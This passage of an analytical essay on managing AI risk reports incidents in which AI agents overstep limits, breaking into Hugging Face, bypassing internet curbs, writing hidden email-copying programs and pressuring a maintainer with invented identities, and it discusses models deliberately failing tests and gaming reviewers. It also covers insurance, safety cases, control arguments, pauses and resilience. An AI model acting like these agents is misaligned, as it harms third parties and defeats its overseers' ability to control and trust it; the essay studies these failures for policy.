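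The independent investigation afterwards was also narrow. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June, which OpenAI described in its own report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for investigators to have much more access, including to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggests retraining models without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

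Repairing a sandbox may leave the cause of a breach in place, so investigators need to look at training. OpenAI found that in some training runs its agents had earned rewards after working around broken tools. It concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (training a model to do what its developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

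Models also change faster than aircraft. Airlines fly the same type of aeroplane for decades, so a lesson from one crash can protect thousands of later flights. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and the next model may fail in a different way.

Companies often discover or report incidents late. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI told Australia about a breach of a government website after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm break-ins by Gemini. These figures come from the TechRadar article, whose author helped found a security company. He counts roughly 30 incidents disclosed by the four companies, and thinks the true number is probably over 80. Eurasia Review's article calls for near-miss records in a common format, so that other companies and countries can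 use them. Without such records, nobody can tell whether incidents are becoming more common or companies are reporting more of them.

One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal judgement, and AI companies have disclosed further incidents since. But the next serious failure may be harder to notice if agents become better at concealing what they do.

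### Insurance

Insurers can cover losses that are unpredictable for each customer because the total across many customers is fairly predictable. If 10,000 households each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a fire that costs $300,000, the insurer expects about ten fires a year, or $3 million in claims. An annual premium of $300 per household covers those claims, but not the insurer's own costs.

If the customers are instead 10,000 companies that use the same AI model, one fault could affect them all. If such a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost each company $300,000, the insurer's average loss is still $3 million a year, but when the fault happens the insurer would have to pay $3 billion at once. Insurers already face this problem with floods, wars and cyberattacks, and they usually respond by limiting or excluding cover.

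Insurers are doing the same with AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard clauses that exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from American business liability policies. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while specialist insurers estimate the biggest AI companies' possible liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, the head of the AI insurer Testudo, says cover on the scale those companies want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some industry officials want the US government to share the liability with insurers, as it has done for terrorism losses since 2002.

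An agent that acts without instructions also creates a problem for insurance, because some policies depend on human fault. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, says that victims may still be able to claim on their own cyber insurance, which generally covers unauthorised access by a person or a program. The company that runs the agent is in a weaker position, because its professional liability policy will generally pay only if someone alleges that the company itself did something wrong.

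Even limited insurance can make AI safer, because insurers often test a system before they cover it and can charge more if it does badly. Insurance is useless against the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### Reviewers who know less

Organisations also ask experts to approve a design before anyone uses it. The reviewer can know less than the designer if checking the work is easier than doing it. Lean's kernels, which check formal mathematical proofs, could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before any mathematician fully understood it, but no similar program can certify that a plan for a power grid is safe.

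Regulators often know less than the companies they oversee, and a more intelligent system would widen that gap. The US aviation regulator, for example, left much of the checking of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and its staff did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

A reviewer's past success is also a poor guide if the system can learn what gets past her. Imagine that she rejects 95 percent of faulty plans, so that an honest engineer's faulty plan has a 5 percent chance of approval. A system that drafts 100 faulty plans, predicts her verdict on each and submits only one that she would approve has a chance of up to

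1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

This assumes that the system predicts her perfectly and that the plans do not all share the same faults. A weaker system would do worse, but still better than 5 percent.

Human review did succeed in one of the British tests. An agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused. A reviewer who can reject work when in doubt does not have to find every fault, but an organisation that depends on the system's work cannot reject all of it.

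For superintelligence, experts also have to supply the numbers that fault trees lack. Barrett and Baum warn that experts have often been badly wrong about progress in AI. They suggest asking AI researchers which steps lead to superintelligence, and forecasting specialists how long such steps usually take. Forecasts should include intermediate steps, so others can check the forecasts before the final step happens.

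### Opponents in security and finance

Security specialists can fairly reply that they have always dealt with opponents who adapt. Consider a guard who can watch only one of two gates each night. A thief could steal $3,000 through gate A or $1,000 through gate B. If the guard always watches A, the thief takes $1,000 through B. If the guard chooses at random but picks A three times in four, the thief's average gain is the same at either gate:

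gate A: 1/4 × $3,000 = $750
gate B: 3/4 × $1,000 = $750

The guard has reduced the loss without estimating how likely a theft is. In 2007, police at Los Angeles airport began using a program based on this kind of calculation to vary where they set up checkpoints.

Dealers in financial markets routinely trade with people who know more than they do. Suppose a share will be worth either $90 or $110, with equal chances, and one trader in five knows which. A dealer who buys and sells at $100 loses money to the informed traders. If the dealer instead buys at $98 and sells at $102, the profit from the other traders covers the losses to the informed ones.

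These methods show that risk management can handle an intelligent opponent, but they only work if the defender knows what the opponent can do and how much is at stake. The guard knows there are only two gates, and the dealer knows the share cannot be worth more than $110. A smarter agent might find a third gate. Human attackers also find ways in that defenders missed, so the difference is partly one of degree. But security teams test their defences by asking skilled people to attack them, and those people could not fully reproduce the attacks of an AI that was better than all of them. Other AI systems could help with the testing, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using them as well as people, but someone would then have to check the AI attackers.

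Defences can also change how an AI system behaves, whereas a lock doesn't change a burglar. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company thinks training meant to help models resist malicious instructions may have caused this, but it isn't sure.

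Government advice already allows for some of this uncertainty. In May 2026, CISA and other security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency (quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*). This advice is sensible as long as people can undo what an agent does. Hugging Face could restore its servers, but it could not be sure of getting back every copy of the four private code repositories that OpenAI's agents had downloaded.

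## What is proposed instead, and whether it would work

If people cannot always undo what an AI system does, they have to assess the system before running it, decide not to build it, or limit the damage it could do. Researchers, companies and campaigners have proposed ways to do each. Someone can support several of these proposals, but the proposals rest on different beliefs about how far and how quickly AI will surpass people.

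### Better estimates of risk

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, keep the engineers' habit of breaking an accident into steps, but replace exact failure rates with broad bands. In outline, assessors do the following:

1. List what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect.
2. Take each item in turn, imagine it at the highest level that is plausible for this system, and ask what harm would become possible. This includes harm from things the system does well, such as planning an attack, as well as from its mistakes.
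3. Write out the steps that lead from the system to the harm.
4. Estimate the chance of each step, given the earlier ones, and multiply.
5. Place the result in one of nine likelihood bands and the harm in one of six severity bands, then read a risk level from 0 to 9 off a table.

Suppose assessors see a 50 percent chance that a model can plan an attack on a water supply, a 5 percent chance that someone then uses it for that, and a 10 percent chance that the attack succeeds and kills about 1,000 people (the numbers are invented). The overall chance is

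0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0025

or 1 in 400, and the table gives a risk level of 5. An event with the same likelihood that killed over 500 million people would get 8. If both were a thousand times less likely, the attack on the water supply would drop to 2, but the global disaster only to 7. The rating of the worst disasters therefore depends much less on a guess about likelihood than a figure for expected deaths does. But this comes from how the table's designers set the levels, and not from any knowledge of AI.

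The method exists as a spreadsheet that was in early testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. They accept that assessors may reach different results for events that have never happened. To avoid underestimating the danger, team members compare the reasons for their estimates and then keep the highest estimate that remains.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compare two methods that aim for more exact figures. One builds a separate estimate for each scenario. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, using

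expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In another invented example, 200 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, with a 5 percent chance of success and $100,000 of damage per successful attack. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker by 20 percent each, the chance of success to 8 percent and the damage by 10 percent, the expected loss rises to about $25 million a year, although no single factor has doubled.

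To estimate such changes, Murray and colleagues asked experts how each factor would change if a model could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. They then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to show how widely the total might vary. In the resulting estimates, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. However, human experts estimated only one scenario, and language models simulating experts estimated the rest. Where both made estimates, the humans expected a much larger rise in losses, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

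*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is meant to extend this approach to loss of control over AI. Early estimates of that risk will have to rely heavily on expert judgement, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out.

The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) illustrates it with phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money. It cites a study in which 54 percent of people clicked on a link in personalised messages written by AI, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. With those figures and some invented ones, a small network would work like this:

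1. Analysts start with a 30 percent chance that a new model writes phishing messages at the 54 percent level. The chance that a person clicks is then 0.3 × 54% + 0.7 × 12%, or about 25 percent.
2. The model passes a test that 90 percent of such models would pass, but only 20 percent of weaker ones.
3. The chance that it writes at the higher level rises to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 66 percent.
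4. The chance of a click rises to about 40 percent. If the developer had set its limit at 30 percent, the model has crossed it.

A Bayesian network makes it easy to update an estimate when new evidence arrives, but the probabilities it needs are hard to find. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs 1,024 of them, and there is no standard way to turn a test result into a probability of real harm. A basic network also can't represent a loop in which attackers respond to defences and defenders respond to the new attacks.

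Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts, who did not choose between the methods. They expected the field to need several models, because two models may give different estimates of a loss but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. They left open how to check a model of a catastrophe that has not happened, and how much to trust language models' assessments of the risks from language models.

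The most serious problem with estimating risk by adding up known scenarios is that this leaves out the unknown ones, so the estimate is likely to be too low. It can still help people choose between safeguards, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

### Thresholds and safety cases

Many AI companies instead use capability thresholds. They decide in advance which safeguards they will add before going further if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The AI company Magic, for example, set a threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of cyberattacks. Other thresholds use words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which a company under commercial pressure can interpret loosely.

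A company can then set out its reasons for going ahead in a safety case. The simplest argument is that the model cannot cause a disaster, because it failed every test of the abilities it would need. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing anything about the model's goals. But it fails once the model passes the tests, and it may mislead people before then, because a model might fail a test deliberately or testers might not bring out its full abilities, as happened when GPT-5.6 Sol first took ARC-AGI-3.

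OpenAI can no longer apply this argument to hacking. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it identified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability, and it began releasing the model two days later. The case for release therefore has to rest on safeguards, such as the public version's refusal of advanced hacking requests.

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe three arguments that could replace inability:

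- **Control:** the safeguards would hold even if the model tried to cause harm.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause harm but would not try to.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

Control is the easiest to test, since developers can have people or other models attack the safeguards, but it grows less convincing as the model becomes more capable than the attackers. Developers would then have to rely more on showing that the model is trustworthy. That requires either evidence of how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching or a reliable way to read its goals from its parameters, and developers have neither for a superhuman system. Deference still requires showing that the advisers can be trusted, although this might be easier for a narrow adviser than for the system it judges.

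Jackson and colleagues recommend using risk estimates as evidence within safety cases, because these are not designed to cover every danger or calculate how likely each one is. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already have to do something similar. They must model the most serious risks, explain why they find them acceptable and state what would make that explanation fail. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and experts disagree about which methods qualify.

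In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. A safety case written just before release would have come too late for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were still being tested at the time. But a safety case for training has to describe a model that does not exist yet, so developers would have to predict its abilities from smaller models, and a jump in ability could make the prediction wrong.

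Companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this promise in February. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the new policy then gives the least protection when the race is closest. Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

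### Waiting until safety is shown

Some people want a rule that no company can waive. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell all signed it. Russell described it as a demand for adequate safety measures more than a ban in the usual sense. Drug companies already follow a similar rule, since they must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it.

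Dario Amodei asked for less in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match that commitment.

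OpenAI went further later that month, after an agent in training got around a limit on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But ARC Prize had listed a score for GPT-6.2 by 20 November, so the pause does not seem to have delayed OpenAI for long.

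A lasting ban would need outside inspectors to check compliance. They cannot easily detect superintelligence before someone builds it, so they would probably have to limit training compute. The hundred thousand chips needed to train a leading model are hard to hide. But if algorithms kept becoming 2.8 times more efficient each year, about 4,600 chips could train an equally capable model three years later. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would apply to more and more ordinary data centres.

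Rival countries would also have to trust the inspections. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This is useful, but falls far short of letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Four days after the agreement, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

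Delay also has a cost. About ten million people die of cancer each year. If superhuman AI could halve that number, each year of waiting would cost five million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost eight billion, so a one-year delay would save more lives on average if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than

5 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,600. Someone who accepts even Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 percent may find that easy to believe. But the delay reduces the risk only if researchers use the time to make AI safer, and if less careful developers do not catch up meanwhile. The cost may also be lower than five million lives, because the Statement would still allow narrower systems that help design drugs.

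The weakest point of this approach may be the condition for ending the ban. People have not agreed on what evidence would show that a superintelligence is safe, and they cannot test one they are not allowed to build. A temporary ban could therefore become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### Making society harder to damage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see power rather than capability as the source of danger, and they prefer a policy of resilience. They think governments should strengthen society's defences, keep ordinary regulation and prepare to respond to harm, without trying to confine advanced AI to a few companies. They argue that confining it could make society more fragile, because many people would depend on the same few systems.

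Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many defences belong outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. They also favour reporting of AI incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These measures would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

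Research on phishing gives their case some support. In the study that found a 54 percent click rate, a language model also detected 97.25 percent of phishing messages without wrongly flagging any genuine ones. If a filter worked that well in practice, only about 1.5 percent of the AI-written messages would get a click, compared with 12 percent of ordinary phishing messages without a filter. But attackers can test their messages against the filter and revise them until one gets through. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, many of the newer defences are also expensive to run and easy to disrupt.

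Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, take a similar approach to individual AI systems. They consider it impractical to list every danger and its probability when an opponent can adapt, and they include the model itself among the possible opponents. They point to more than 100 strategies from other fields that don't require such a list or its probabilities. For instance, an engineer can put several different filters in a row, or design a system to stop and call a person when something unusual happens. Reviewers on one project that used a language model went through the strategies to find ways to reduce false answers. They judged 15 percent both new to them and highly promising, although the project did not involve an attacker.

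Resilience depends on time to adapt. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor expect in the spread of AI would delay defences too. A criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital may run old software for years. Like learning from accidents, resilience also requires that people can still respond after the first serious failure. They might not be able to if an AI system had taken control of the institutions meant to respond.

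### How large a gap, and how fast

The pace of progress affects all four approaches. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months. A developer that tests its models twice a year would have to set its threshold at about a third of the level it considers dangerous, or a new model could pass that level between tests. If the length instead doubles every seven months, a threshold at a little over half that level would be enough.

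| Approach | What one would have to believe about the gap |
|---|---|
| Better estimates | AI stays close enough to human ability for experts to foresee most of what it might do, and changes slowly enough for their estimates to stay current. |
| Thresholds and safety cases | The gap may become large, but tests will reveal dangerous abilities in time to add safeguards. |
| Waiting | The gap could become large before anyone noticed, and the first serious failure could be permanent. |
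| Resilience | AI may become far more capable than people, but it will gain power slowly enough for society to adapt. |

Governments have mostly acted as though there will be time to test and respond. California requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. None of these measures prohibits superintelligence or requires a company to prove that a model is safe before training it.
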